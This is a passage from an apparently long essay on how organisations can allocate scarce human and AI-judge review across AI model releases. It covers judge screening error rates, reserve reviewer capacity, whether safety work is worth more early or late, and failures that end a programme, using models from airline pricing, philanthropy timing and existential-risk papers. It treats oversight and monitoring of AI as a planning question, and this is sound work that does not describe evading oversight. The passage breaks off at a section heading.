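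In one of their examples, 30% of outputs are wrong, and the judge rejects 10% of the correct outputs and passes 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, it passes 63 correct ones and 6 wrong ones. Human reviewers who see only those approve 91% of what they check, compared with 70% without the judge, so they waste less time. But the judge also rejects 7 correct outputs, which the AI workers must redo (own calculation).

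Whether screening by the judge is worthwhile depends on whether people have time to check every output. Suppose the AI workers can produce 100 outputs in a given period. If people can check only 50, screening raises the number of approved outputs from 35 to 46. If people can check all 100, they approve 70 without the judge, but only 64 if the judge screens as many as it can (own calculation, with the same judge error rates in both cases).

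Lin and Zhang show that the best policy changes in four steps as the number of reviewers grows:

1. When people are very scarce, the judge should screen everything.
2. When the judge has no time left, the extra outputs should go straight to people.
3. When the AI workers have no time left, the judge should screen less, even if it is sometimes idle, because its false rejections use up their time.
4. When people can check everything, the judge should screen nothing.

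A judge can also be strict with some kinds of work and lenient with others. In another of their examples, it rejects 15% of correct outputs and passes 10% of wrong ones for one kind of task. For a second kind, it rejects 5% of correct outputs and passes 40% of wrong ones. When people are scarce, the judge should screen the first kind, because 95% of what it passes is correct, compared with 85% for the second. When the AI workers are scarce, it should screen the second kind, because 16% of its rejections are mistakes, compared with 28% for the first (own calculation).

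Dividing outputs correctly between the judge and human reviewers was not enough to keep the queues short in the simulations. A policy that did so while accepting new tasks whenever an AI worker was free approved as many outputs as the best policy, but its queue for human review grew without limit. The best policy also capped the amount of work in progress.

The model counts approved outputs, not harm, and assumes that people catch every mistake the judge lets through, so a bad judge can waste time but can't let a dangerous output reach the public. At the software company, however, about a third of pull requests had no human review by the end. When a judge's approval replaces a person's, its false approvals matter much more than its false rejections. An organisation that uses a premium model to decide which releases skip human review should therefore set it to be strict, even if people then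 waste time on false alarms.

### How much capacity to keep free

Screening reduces the demand for reviewers, but some needs can't be predicted. An incident may require experts tomorrow, or a routine test may turn up something alarming in a model due for release next week. If routine work has filled every reviewer's calendar, the organisation has to interrupt a review or delay the urgent one.

Airlines have a similar problem. Tourists book cheap seats early, while business travellers pay more but book late, so an airline that sells every seat to the first customers has none left for those who would pay more. In 1972, Kenneth Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published a rule for how many seats to hold back, and the same rule applies to reviewer-weeks.

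Suppose a week of routine review is worth r and a week of urgent review is worth u. An organisation that is thinking of keeping a yth week free can use it for routine work now and gain r for certain. If it keeps the week free, it gains u only if urgent work turns out to need at least y weeks. It should therefore keep the yth week free if

u × P(urgent need ≥ y weeks) > r

The chance on the left falls as y grows, so the organisation adds weeks to the reserve until the condition fails.

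Suppose a team has ten reviewer-weeks a quarter, and urgent work is worth five times as much as routine work. The team should keep a week free if the chance of needing it for urgent work is above one in five. The number of weeks needed for urgent work averages two a quarter and follows a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of independent events in a fixed period. The results follow (own calculation).

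| Week in the reserve | Chance that urgent work needs it | Gain from keeping it free (routine week = 1) | Keep it free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 86% | 4.3 | Yes |
| Second | 59% | 3.0 | Yes |
| Third | 32% | 1.6 | Yes |
| Fourth | 14% | 0.7 | No |

The team should keep three weeks free and schedule seven weeks of routine work. This plan is worth 15.9 units on average, compared with 10 for a team that fills its calendar and 15.3 for one that reserves only the two weeks it expects to need. There is still a 14% chance that three weeks won't be enough.

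The size of the reserve is not very sensitive to the value of urgent work. If urgent work were worth 20 times as much as routine work instead of five times, the team should keep five weeks free. If it were worth three times as much, the team should keep two weeks free.

The reserve is much more sensitive to the pattern of urgent needs. Suppose that only one quarter in four brings urgent work, but that work takes eight weeks. The average is still two weeks per quarter, but the team has a 25% chance of needing the eighth week, so it should keep all eight free (own calculation). An organisation that knows only its average need can get the reserve badly wrong. Investigations of serious incidents are probably closer to this pattern than to a steady flow of small jobs.

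The rule also assumes that routine requests come first and that there are enough of them to fill the calendar. In practice, routine and urgent requests both arrive throughout the quarter, so the team should shrink the reserve as time passes. Halfway through the quarter, it can expect one more week of urgent need and should keep two weeks free. With a month left, it should keep one week free (own calculation).

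### Why a reserve of people is different from a reserve of money

Reviewers' time can't be saved for later, so keeping reviewers in reserve for urgent work wastes any week in which none arrives. Money held in reserve remains available until it is needed, as do plane seats held back for customers who book late.

The simplest way to make a reserve of people less wasteful is to let urgent work go first. With one reviewer who is busy 95% of the time, work waits an average of 19 review times. If urgent work takes up 15% of the reviewer's time and always goes to the front of the queue, it waits only 1.1 review times, and the wait for routine work rises from 19 to 22. If the reviewer can also interrupt a review to start an urgent one, the wait for urgent work falls to 0.2 (own calculation).

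Routine work that can wait provides reserve capacity, because its reviewers can be moved to urgent cases. If an urgent case takes a week in January, the team can do the displaced routine work in February. This stops working when the postponed work has a deadline or the urgent work lasts too long. It also works badly for reviews that are hard to resume, such as one where the evaluators have live access to a training run that will continue while they are away.

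Reviewers in reserve can also do useful work that they can drop at once, such as improving the automated tests or checking how many planted flaws the premium model finds. Let w be the value of a week of such work. The organisation then gains u from a reserve week if urgent work needs it and w if it does not, so it should keep the yth week free if the chance of needing it is above

(r − w) ÷ (u − w)

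If this work is worth 60% as much as routine review, the team in the example should hold in reserve any week with more than a 9% chance of being needed. This raises the reserve from three weeks to four (own calculation).

Lykouris and Weng's program sends some posts to human reviewers mainly to learn from their decisions. It puts these posts at the front of the queue but allows only one of them to wait at a time. Reviewers assigned permanently to such posts would be idle when few came in and too busy at other times. An organisation that wants its experts to examine random releases could use the same rule to keep those examinations from crowding out other reviews.

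### How reserves disappear

A reserve is easy to take away because the resulting loss is rarely visible. In the example, urgent work leaves the third week unused in 68% of quarters, and there is a 21% chance that it stays unused for a whole year. There is always a team with a real release that could use the week. Giving it to that team is usually the right choice in hindsight, but loses 0.6 units a quarter on average (own calculation). A year later, the second week can be given away for the same reason.

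Teams may also call their work urgent to get ahead in the queue. If half of all requests are marked urgent, the label no longer helps decide what to do first. An organisation can protect the reserve by defining in advance what counts as urgent and by putting someone who isn't responsible for routine reviews in charge of the reserve. It can lend reserve reviewers to other teams as long as those teams agree to return them within a day.

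Managers often do the opposite with money, holding it back for most of the year and then rushing to spend it before it lapses. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney studied this in US federal purchasing. In the last week of the fiscal year, agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts as in an average week during the rest of the year, and information-technology projects bought at the end of the year had lower quality ratings. The Justice Department, which could carry unspent money for such projects into later years, had a much smaller rush.

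The rush alone doesn't prove waste, because an agency that can't predict its needs should save some money for emergencies and spend what is left when the danger has passed. The threshold rule leads to the same pattern of spending. The low ratings are better evidence of waste, because they suggest that the agencies bought things they would not have chosen with more time. An organisation that suddenly orders five deep reviews in December could also get poor work, since good evaluators need notice and access. It can avoid this by letting unspent money carry over, or by keeping a list of useful work ready to start at short notice.

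Salaried reviewers should use all their spare working hours each week, even on minor releases, unless they could not interrupt a review for an urgent case.

### Finding people after the need appears

An organisation with many employees may not need a large standing reserve if it can reassign staff when they are needed. In August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. At 21 working days a month, that is about 3,150 person-days a month, or six times the labour in Apollo's whole four-month assignment at OpenAI (own calculation). A company is unlikely to keep that many people idle as a reserve.

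The move shows that a large developer can find labour quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the developer can find reviewers quickly, since few product engineers have the expertise for a deep review. The products those engineers had worked on may also have become riskier for a while, because Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months as a reasonable time for a team to regain its understanding of an important system after an expert leaves.

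The possibility of moving people reduces the reserve that an organisation needs, because urgent work that finds no free reviewer is delayed and not lost. Let v be the value of urgent work that reassigned staff do later, after subtracting the cost of moving them. Keeping a week free then gains only u − v when urgent work needs it, so the condition becomes

(u − v) × P(urgent need ≥ y weeks) > r

If reassigned staff could achieve 3 of the 5 units in the example, the team should keep two weeks free instead of three (own calculation). If they arrived too late to prevent any harm, v would be zero and the team should still keep three weeks free.

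The right reserve therefore depends on how fast the harm grows. When a weakness in a company's own systems can wait a month, the company can rely on reassigning staff. But when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, most of the harm may happen in the first days, before reassigned staff have learned enough to help. The standing reserve should consist of experts who would be needed in those days and whose skills the organisation can't find among its other employees.

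Small organisations have fewer people to move. An evaluator with 20 employees can't reassign 150 engineers, and if all its clients have an emergency in the same month, it can't move staff from one client's work to another's. It has more reason than a large developer to keep a reserve, but less money to pay for one. A developer that relies on outside evaluators could partly solve this by paying them to keep some staff free. But an evaluator that takes no money from the developer, like Transluce in its OpenAI pilot, may need someone else to pay for its reserve.

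## Whether safety effort is worth more early or late

A review can produce something the organisation will use again in later releases, such as a fix, a new test or a better idea of where to look. An early review then helps more releases than a late one, which is a reason to do it sooner. The thresholds for spending a review don't account for this later benefit.

### A test that works on later releases

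The organisation with six releases and two reviews should review the first release only if doing so would avert at least 0.634 units of harm. If the review would avert 0.5 units, then on that figure alone the organisation should wait.

Now suppose that reviewing the first release would also produce an automated test that takes little effort to run and averts 10% as much harm as a deep review of each later release. Deep reviews of the five later releases would avert an average of 0.5 units each, so the test would avert an average of 0.05 units per release, or 0.25 in total. It would also leave 10% less harm for the organisation's other review to find, reducing that review's value of 0.775 units by about 0.078. The net gain from reusing the test is 0.172 units, which raises the value of reviewing the first release to 0.672, so the organisation should review it (own calculation).

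This assumes that only a review of the first release could produce the test. If the first deep review would produce it whenever it happened, the organisation would lose only one use of the test by waiting for the second release. The threshold for reviewing the first release would then be 0.548, so the organisation should wait after all if the first release is worth 0.5 (own calculation). Reuse is a stronger reason to review early when the chance to learn will disappear, such as when the training run will end or the engineers who designed it are about to leave.

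Tests also go out of date. If this one became half as effective with every release, it would avert only 0.097 units on the five later releases instead of 0.25, and the first release would again fall short of the threshold (own calculation). A fix to training code that every later model uses may last much longer than a test for one way of tricking one model. Before choosing which release to review, the organisation should ask its reviewers what they expect to reuse. It should also give them time to turn their findings into tests, so that later releases benefit from them.

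### Learning where review matters

A review also shows where the next one might do the most good. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) measured how much this kind of learning saves when people check AI predictions. The study used 68 multiple-choice questions from a survey of more than 2,000 people, and GPT-4.1-mini had predicted each person's answers. The researchers wanted to estimate the average answer to each question from these predictions and a limited number of real answers, or labels.

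A question needs many labels if people's answers vary in ways the model does not predict. Let A be the variance that remains after the best use of the model's predictions, w the importance of the question and c the cost of a label. If A were known, the number of labels for each question should be proportional to √(w × A ÷ c). A question with four times the remaining variance should get twice as many labels.

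Nobody knows A in advance, so the method estimates it from the labels as they arrive:

1. It buys three labels for every question.
2. It estimates A for each question and adds a margin for uncertainty, as the routing program ADP-HT does for models with few trials.
3. It gives the next label to the question with the highest value of w × (A + margin) ÷ (c × n²), where n is the number of labels the question already has. The error in the average is A ÷ n, and one more label reduces it by about A ÷ n².
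4. It updates its estimates and repeats the last two steps until the money runs out.

In simulations with 100 questions that differed widely, this method matched the accuracy of an equal division of labels with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On the real survey, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. Less improvement was possible on the real questions, because even knowing every A in advance would have reduced the error by only about 9% compared with an equal division (own calculation).

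With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, dividing the labels equally among questions was more accurate. The method did worse mainly because of questions with only two possible answers. If most of the first few people gave the same answer, the method classified the question as easy and collected fewer labels for it while its estimate was still wrong.

An organisation could make the same mistake after three deep reviews of its coding agents find nothing. It will probably never complete 24 deep reviews of each kind of product, so it should spread its first reviews fairly evenly across products and concentrate on one kind only when the difference is large. Smaller checks, such as reading 50 records from each product, would give it more to learn from. Even then, the survey method is designed to produce accurate averages rather than to find rare and disastrous flaws.

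### Five effects over decades

People concerned with *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, have asked for years whether to act early or late. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord described five main effects to consider. The table lists them, with added examples from a release programme.

| Effect | Why timing matters | Favours | Example in a release programme |
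|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | The further away a danger is, the harder it is to know what will help | Later work | Designing tests for a model two generations away |
| Course setting | A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens | Earlier work | Discovering that the automated tests look for the wrong flaws |
| Self-improvement | Lasting skills are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner | Earlier work | Training a reviewer |
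| Growth | Early effort can attract more people and money | Earlier work | Persuading the company to pay for a second team |
| Serial depth | Some steps can't start until others are complete | Earlier work | Getting access, then building tests, then running them |

Ord concluded that people should begin with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific dangers for later decades. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it could easily address the wrong danger or duplicate work that others would do anyway. Early work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much as later work. These are rough judgements, and he was least sure about serial depth, since the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

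He allowed for some early research on specific dangers, for example to find out whether a danger is real or to give the field academic standing. A commenter on the essay went further, arguing that concrete research teaches people things that no amount of planning would. Deep reviews support this argument. A three-week review can both stop a bad release and reveal that the automated tests are checking for the wrong things, so an organisation that postponed all direct work would also postpone much of its course setting.

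### Preparing for an uncertain date

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave three reasons to do more direct work early: nobody knows when a danger will arrive, work on a problem has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the danger later. Only people working now can prepare for a danger that arrives soon, but many others will have had time to help if it arrives late.

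He compared safety work for two cases: human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") and arriving 20 to 70 years from now ("later"). The value of an extra unit of work for the first case, relative to the second, is

(p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here p is the probability of the case, n is how relevant present work will turn out to be, and r is the total amount of work people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution. The last ratio is inverted because of diminishing returns. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of research or ten thousand, each doubling of the work adds roughly the same chance of solving it, so one extra year of research adds a chance proportional to 1 ÷ r.

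Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work for the less likely case was about three times as valuable, mainly because that case would receive only a tenth as much work in total.

In a second model, he assumed that early work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today still means 1% more work in total when the danger arrives. The ratio then depends only on the two probabilities and on how much work people have already done for each case. With the median estimates, work for the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable as work for the earlier one.

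Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and he warned that different people's estimates could lead to opposite conclusions. The first model gives a ratio of about one eighth if every estimate is at its lowest and about 150 if every estimate is at its highest (own calculation). The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for deciding between early and late effort.

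The first model applies almost unchanged to a release programme. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unusually dangerous model will arrive in March and an 80% chance that it will arrive in December, and that the two would need different preparations. The organisation expects to have done 10 weeks of preparation for a March arrival or 100 weeks for a December one. An extra week is worth 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.02 if spent on March and 0.8 ÷ 100 = 0.008 if spent on December. The week is therefore better spent on March, even though a March arrival is only a quarter as likely (own calculation).

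### A spending schedule for safety work

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate how much of its money a funder should spend each year. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. In their model, one funder controls all the money for reducing the risks of AGI and wants the highest chance that AGI's arrival goes well.

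Money can buy two things. *Research* includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. *Influence* is control over how AI is developed, through personal contacts or policy, for example. Let M be the money left, R the stock of research and I the stock of influence, and let x and y be the amounts spent on research and influence each year. With the default values, the three stocks change at these yearly rates:

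- M grows by r × M − x − y, where r is the rate of return on unspent money.
- R grows by x^0.3 − 0.03 × R.
- I grows by k × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I, where k falls as more groups compete for influence.

The exponents on spending are small, so returns diminish steeply. Doubling the research budget adds research to the stock only 23% faster. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date, while influence loses half its value in less than three years.

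The model combines research and influence into a single measure of preparedness. The chance of success rises slowly with preparedness at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A program averages this chance over the possible arrival dates of AGI, with a small discount for other catastrophes, and searches for the spending schedule that maximizes the average.

The model can include a *fire alarm*, a moment when the funder learns that AGI is a known, short time away and can release some of the remaining money. The main results leave it out. When Cook and Corlouer let the funder spend 10% of its money in the six months after an alarm, the value of the best schedule rose by 36%. They also found, to their surprise, that an alarm made it better to spend faster beforehand. But in a later appendix they expect the opposite, that removing the alarm would make faster spending better, so it is unclear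 from the model whether the possibility of an alarm favors faster or slower spending before it.

The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital, were roughly as follows. The ranges are there because the article gives different figures in different places.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI by 2030 (median) | AGI by 2040 (median) | AGI by 2050 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
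| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases. Actual spending at the time was at most 3%. The best schedule was usually 5–15% better than spending only the returns on the capital. Funders should spend fastest on hard problems when time is short, and slowest on them when time is long. A funder far from the steep part of the success curve gains little from small amounts of work. If it expects to have enough time, it should save until it can pay for enough work to reach the steep part.

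Several inputs are now out of date. The authors took their 2040 date from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the average forecast is now much earlier. They estimated that the effective altruism movement, which paid for much of this work, had $32.3 billion available, including $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the next month. They also assumed that this wealth was growing by 20% a year, but without his fortune it would have grown by about 6–7% a year since 2015 (own calculation).

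Correcting for an earlier date favours faster spending, but correcting for less money and slower growth favours slower spending. Changing one number is therefore not enough to update the 5–35% range.

A version of the model with uncertain inputs gave lower figures. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and a schedule with one change of rate spent about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results come from a small number of simulations. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used another simple model and found a rate of only 5% a year even if AGI was likely within a decade. In these simple models, a nearer date calls for faster spending, but the recommended rates differ.

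Small changes in a forecast of when AGI will arrive have little effect on how well a spending schedule works. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a funder who expects AGI around 2027 with one who expects it around 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later date and then learned that the earlier one was right could gain 35–40% by changing its schedule. But moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the early date made almost no difference. A release planner can probably also use a rough forecast, and refine it only if another plausible forecast would lead to a very different plan.

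Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to the choice a review team faces. In it, the community has a single stock of resources that grow, such as people, skills and trust, and can turn some of them into direct work. That work loses about 39% of its value each year (own calculation from the model's rate). The best policy used 5–10% of the stock a year if AGI was likely by 2030, and at most about 3% a year if it was likely by 2040 or 2050.

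The heaviest use came after the most likely year for AGI. A reader of the forum version, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, thought this odd enough that it might count against the model. The result follows from assuming that, after that year, the community's capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI falls. A review team should be wary of the same reasoning, because the team may stop growing long before the danger ends.

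### When other funders react

The economist Philip Trammell objected that few funders control the whole budget. A funder that controls only part of it has to consider what the others will do and how they will react, so its best schedule may differ from the best schedule for everyone together.

Suppose there are 12 units of avertable harm this year and 12 next year, and each $1 million of work averts half of what remains in that year. Other funders plan to spend $2 million this year and nothing next year. A small funder with $1 million would avert 1.5 units by spending it now and 6 by waiting. The small funder should therefore save everything, even though a single funder with all $3 million could do no better than spending $2 million this year and $1 million next year (own calculation). The answer could change if the other funders responded by moving money between the two years.

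Cook accepted the point but thought one funder was a good enough approximation, since the people who pay for work on AI risk share a goal. He added that the project had begun with a narrower field, the prevention of vast suffering caused by AI, which has one large funder. The approximation is probably worse for a release programme, because a developer, an outside evaluator and a government institute may all want safe models, but they have different budgets and different reasons to leave the work to someone else.

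Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable. In one, the model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the fire alarm and 0.05 after it, so the comparison between the two periods depends on the unit of money. Measuring in dollars instead of millions of dollars makes spending before the alarm look about 32 times better relative to spending after it (own calculation). Cook replied that this mistake does not affect the main results, because they assume no spending after the alarm.

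### Leaving work to later AI

Cook and Corlouer mostly treated AI progress and safety research as separate, and did not expect this to matter much. That assumption looks weaker now that OpenAI's researchers use AI agents heavily. If AI will soon do most safety research, people might do better to save their effort until then. Some even say that most of the useful work will happen in a short period just before or after very powerful AI arrives.

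How much early work would still matter depends on whether AI adds to human work or multiplies it, a distinction that *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* draws. If people do 10 units of groundwork a year for five years and AI then adds 1,000 units, one more year of groundwork would increase the total by about 1%. If AI instead turned each unit of groundwork into 20 units of results, one more year would increase the total by 20% (own calculation). A review team's old records may well fit the multiplying model, since a future AI reviewer could learn from every case in which experts recorded what they found and why it mattered.

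For a project of several months that mostly needs research and engineering labour, *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests compromising by writing a detailed plan now, working on something else, and letting AI agents carry out the plan when they are good enough.

Delaying safety work leaves the releases made in the meantime without its protection. Suppose a new monitoring tool would avert 1 unit of harm from each monthly release, and would take reviewers ten weeks to build today but only two weeks in six months, with the help of better agents. Waiting would save eight weeks of reviewer time but leave six more releases without the tool. The organisation should therefore build it now unless a week of reviewer time could avert more than 0.75 units of harm elsewhere (own calculation, assuming the tool is ready as soon as work on it starts). Falling model prices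 would strengthen the case for waiting only if computing were a large part of the tool's cost.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that AI can already run many procedures that people have designed, and that automating these improves safety immediately. It expresses much more doubt that current systems can do the research itself, including coming up with the ideas. A team could therefore automate its routine tests now and reserve its people for deciding what to test.

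Cotton-Barratt returned to the subject in 2024 and asked how automation would change the amount a developer must invest in safety. To stay safe, the developer has to invest more if AI speeds up the work of making models more capable before it speeds up safety research, and less if safety research speeds up first. He thought capabilities work was more likely to speed up first, because its progress is easier to measure, which makes it easier to automate.

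Cotton-Barratt thought the need for safety investment would probably peak when AI is somewhat more intelligent than people. He reasoned that AI of about human level would find it hard to build up an independent base of power, and that by the time AI is vastly superior, researchers will have better theory and more practice. He was not very confident about this, and his argument concerns existential catastrophe, not the ordinary harms that most releases could cause. But if he is right, saving effort until AI is very powerful would leave too little for when it was needed most. He also warned against neglecting the first dangerous systems, since nobody can go back and make them safe later.

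MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, examined which tasks people can leave to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. They accepted that waiting is sometimes right. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, a search for new drugs by hand today will soon count for little. They gave several reasons why other tasks can't wait, and most have a counterpart in release reviews:

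- Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. A better reviewer next year can't prevent harm from a model that is already in use.
- Some opportunities close. A developer may agree to give evaluators access while it is negotiating a contract, but not afterwards.
- Some work takes years however clever the helper is. People still need time to negotiate, to learn and to replace those in charge.
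- Early work can bring forward the moment when AI becomes useful. A team can collect good data, write precise questions and get permission to use AI on confidential material.

The last reason weakens the case for waiting even if AI will do most of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when progress is very fast, getting AI help a few months earlier could be enormously valuable, and the help might even arrive before the problem does. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also argues that people would lose something by postponing everything, even if they expect powerful AI to be far away. Its examples include building a community of AI safety researchers in China, which would probably take a long time.

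Donors have the same disagreement about money. *We need unhobbled donors* claims that giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late, because new organisations need years to earn trust. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* adds that giving now creates more good opportunities to give within one to five years. It quotes MacAskill himself as saying that the best use of money is often to spend it now on whatever will allow more and better spending at the crucial time. So the dispute is mainly about which spending now has that effect. An organisation with only two reviews can't assume that using one too early is a small mistake, because that review may be much more useful later.

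Ord has also revised his advice, and in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) he argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates for the arrival of AI that transforms the world. His median is 2038, but he gives a 10% chance that it will come within three years and a 10% chance that it will take more than a century. He sees about a one-in-five chance that it will come within five years, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. He recommends some slow projects, such as founding a field or training students, alongside work that would help if powerful AI came soon.

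Ord now adds that direct work on AI safety is more valuable today because it is more neglected than it will be later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that a slow project will finish too late. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's 2015 argument and partly departs from Ord's earlier advice to leave most direct work for later decades.

### From decades to months

The yearly spending rates apply to capital that grows for decades before one decisive event, so they don't carry over to a series of releases. Even at 20% a year, money grows by only 1.5% a month (own calculation), so investment returns are no reason to skip a review this month.

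Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait here than it was for Ord, who was thinking of dangers 25 to 35 years away. Next month's model usually resembles this month's, so reviewers can have a good idea of what to test before they see it.

Self-improvement is still a reason to work early, but only if the programme lasts long enough. Suppose an expert spends two months, or about eight weeks of work, training a colleague who can then do two weeks' worth of expert review each month. The colleague's reviews make up for the training time after four more months. The training therefore produces a net gain of twelve weeks of expert work in a twelve-month programme, but a net loss of two weeks in a five-month one (own calculation). An organisation that expects to cancel a product line soon should use its experts for reviews instead of training.

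Learning matters more in a release programme than in most philanthropy. Someone preparing for the arrival of AGI may not find out whether the preparation was any good until it is too late to change it. A developer with monthly releases can try a test in March, see by May what it missed, and improve it for June, so small experiments early in the year are worthwhile even when they avert little harm themselves.

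New generations of models limit how long such lessons last. Suppose the six releases in the example belong to two generations of three, and a test found in one generation is useless in the next. If the test averts 0.05 units on each later release it works for, finding it at the first release of a generation averts 0.1 units over the next two. Finding it at the second averts 0.05, and finding it at the third averts nothing (own calculation). The organisation should therefore lower its threshold for a deep review at the start of each generation, even if that comes late in the year.

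## When one failure ends or outlasts the programme

The threshold rule adds up the harm that reviews prevent at each release. This works if each release succeeds or fails on its own, but a bad enough failure can close a company or leave a dangerous model in circulation for years. The possibility that a programme will end for outside reasons, such as a cancelled product line, lowers the threshold for using a review. When a failure can end the programme, a review also changes the chance of any later releases.

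### Two releases and one review

Suppose a programme has two releases and one review. The first release has a 30% chance of a serious failure and the second has a 50% chance. Reviewing a release would halve its chance of failure. The organisation knows both figures at the start. The table compares the choices on three measures (own calculation).

| What the organisation wants | Review the first | Review the second |
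|---|---|---|
| Most successes, if a failure ends nothing | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Most successes, if a failure ends the programme | 1.275 | 1.225 |
| Best chance of reaching the end without a failure | 0.425 | 0.525 |

If the programme continues after a failure, the organisation should review the riskier release, which here is the second. If a failure ends the programme and each success is worth 1, it should review the first, because a safer first release makes the second more likely to happen. Reviewing the first gives an expected value of 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 1.275, compared with 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 1.225 for reviewing the second. But if all that matters is reaching the end, the organisation should review the second, because the chance of completing both releases is then 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, compared with 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for reviewing the first. The organisation has to state its objective before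 calculating, because the best choice depends on the objective even when the risks are the same.

Many organisations care about both successes and failures. Reviewing the second release instead of the first lowers the expected number of successes by 0.05 and the chance of a failure by 10 percentage points. If a failure does harm equal to the value of L successes, besides ending the programme, reviewing the second release is better when L is above 0.5 (own calculation). A developer that counts only its own lost releases would review the first, even though the people who would suffer the harm may want it to review the second.

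The recursion for a longer programme needs one change. Let s be the chance of getting through the current release without a review and s′ the chance with one, and let V now be the expected number of later successes. Reviewing gives s′ × (1 + V(n−1, k−1)) and saving gives s × (1 + V(n−1, k)), so the organisation should

review if s′ ÷ s ≥ (1 + V(n−1, k)) ÷ (1 + V(n−1, k−1))

The threshold is now a ratio instead of a difference. In the example, the left side is 0.85 ÷ 0.7 = 1.21 and the right side is 1.75 ÷ 1.5 = 1.17, so the organisation reviews the first release. If it only wants to reach the end of the programme, V is the chance of getting through the later releases and the 1s drop out. The right side becomes 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5, which is greater than 1.21, so the organisation saves the review for later.

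Operations researchers have studied the same conflict of aims in air combat. *The Fighter Problem* (Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn, 2011) describes a plane that carries a fixed number of missiles and meets enemies at random times. Each extra missile it fires at an enemy makes a hit more likely, but by less than the one before, and an enemy that survives may shoot the plane down. A bomber's aim is to reach its target, while a fighter's is to shoot down as many enemies as possible. The missiles are like the reviewer-weeks that an organisation can divide among releases.

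Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn prove that a fighter pilot who cannot be shot down should never fire fewer missiles at an enemy because he has more of them. But if any enemy that survives his fire will destroy him, an extra missile can mean that he should fire fewer at the present enemy. Suppose each missile has a 50% chance of hitting and the pilot expects to meet more than about 2.7 further enemies. With four missiles, he should fire three at the present enemy. With five, he should fire only two, because the three he saves can cover two more encounters. When a failure would end the programme, an organisation that receives extra reviewer-weeks should therefore recalculate its plan, since it may be best to spend less time on the current release than before.

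### If later risk stays high

Philosophers have debated a larger version of this problem, in which the programme is human history and the failure is extinction. Many people who think extinction is likely this century conclude that reducing the risk has enormous value. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used a model he built on work by Toby Ord and Tom Adamczewski to argue that a high risk can weaken this conclusion.

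In the model, each period that humanity survives is worth v, and the chance of extinction is r in every period, forever. An action removes a fraction f of this period's risk and leaves later risk unchanged. Its value follows in three lines:

1. Surviving this period is worth v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.
2. The action raises the chance of surviving it by r − (1 − f)r = fr.
3. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

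The result does not depend on the risk r. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points and protects a future worth five periods, so the gain is half a period. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by one point and protects a future worth 50 periods, so the gain is again half a period. In *The expected value of the long-term future*, Adamczewski (2017) had made the same point about how long civilisation can expect to last. Adamczewski explains, in a version signed Sittler, that a low risk means a longer future but also leaves less risk to remove, and that the two effects cancel.

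The most important assumption, in the first line, is that every later period is as dangerous as this one. Under that assumption, preventing extinction now protects us only until the next danger, so it can never be worth more than the value of one period.

When applied to releases, the model gives no reason to save a review. If every release has a 20% chance of ending the programme, a review used now is worth fv, but one saved for the next release is worth only 0.8fv, because the next release may never happen (own calculation).

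A lasting improvement is worth more than one that affects only the current period. In the same model, removing a fraction f of the risk in every period is worth f ÷ (1 − f) × v/r. With a risk of 20%, a 10% reduction in every period is worth 0.56 periods, compared with 0.1 for a reduction in this period alone. A review that leads to a fix in the training code could therefore be worth over five times as much as one that repairs a single model, if the fix keeps working.

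### If the danger passes

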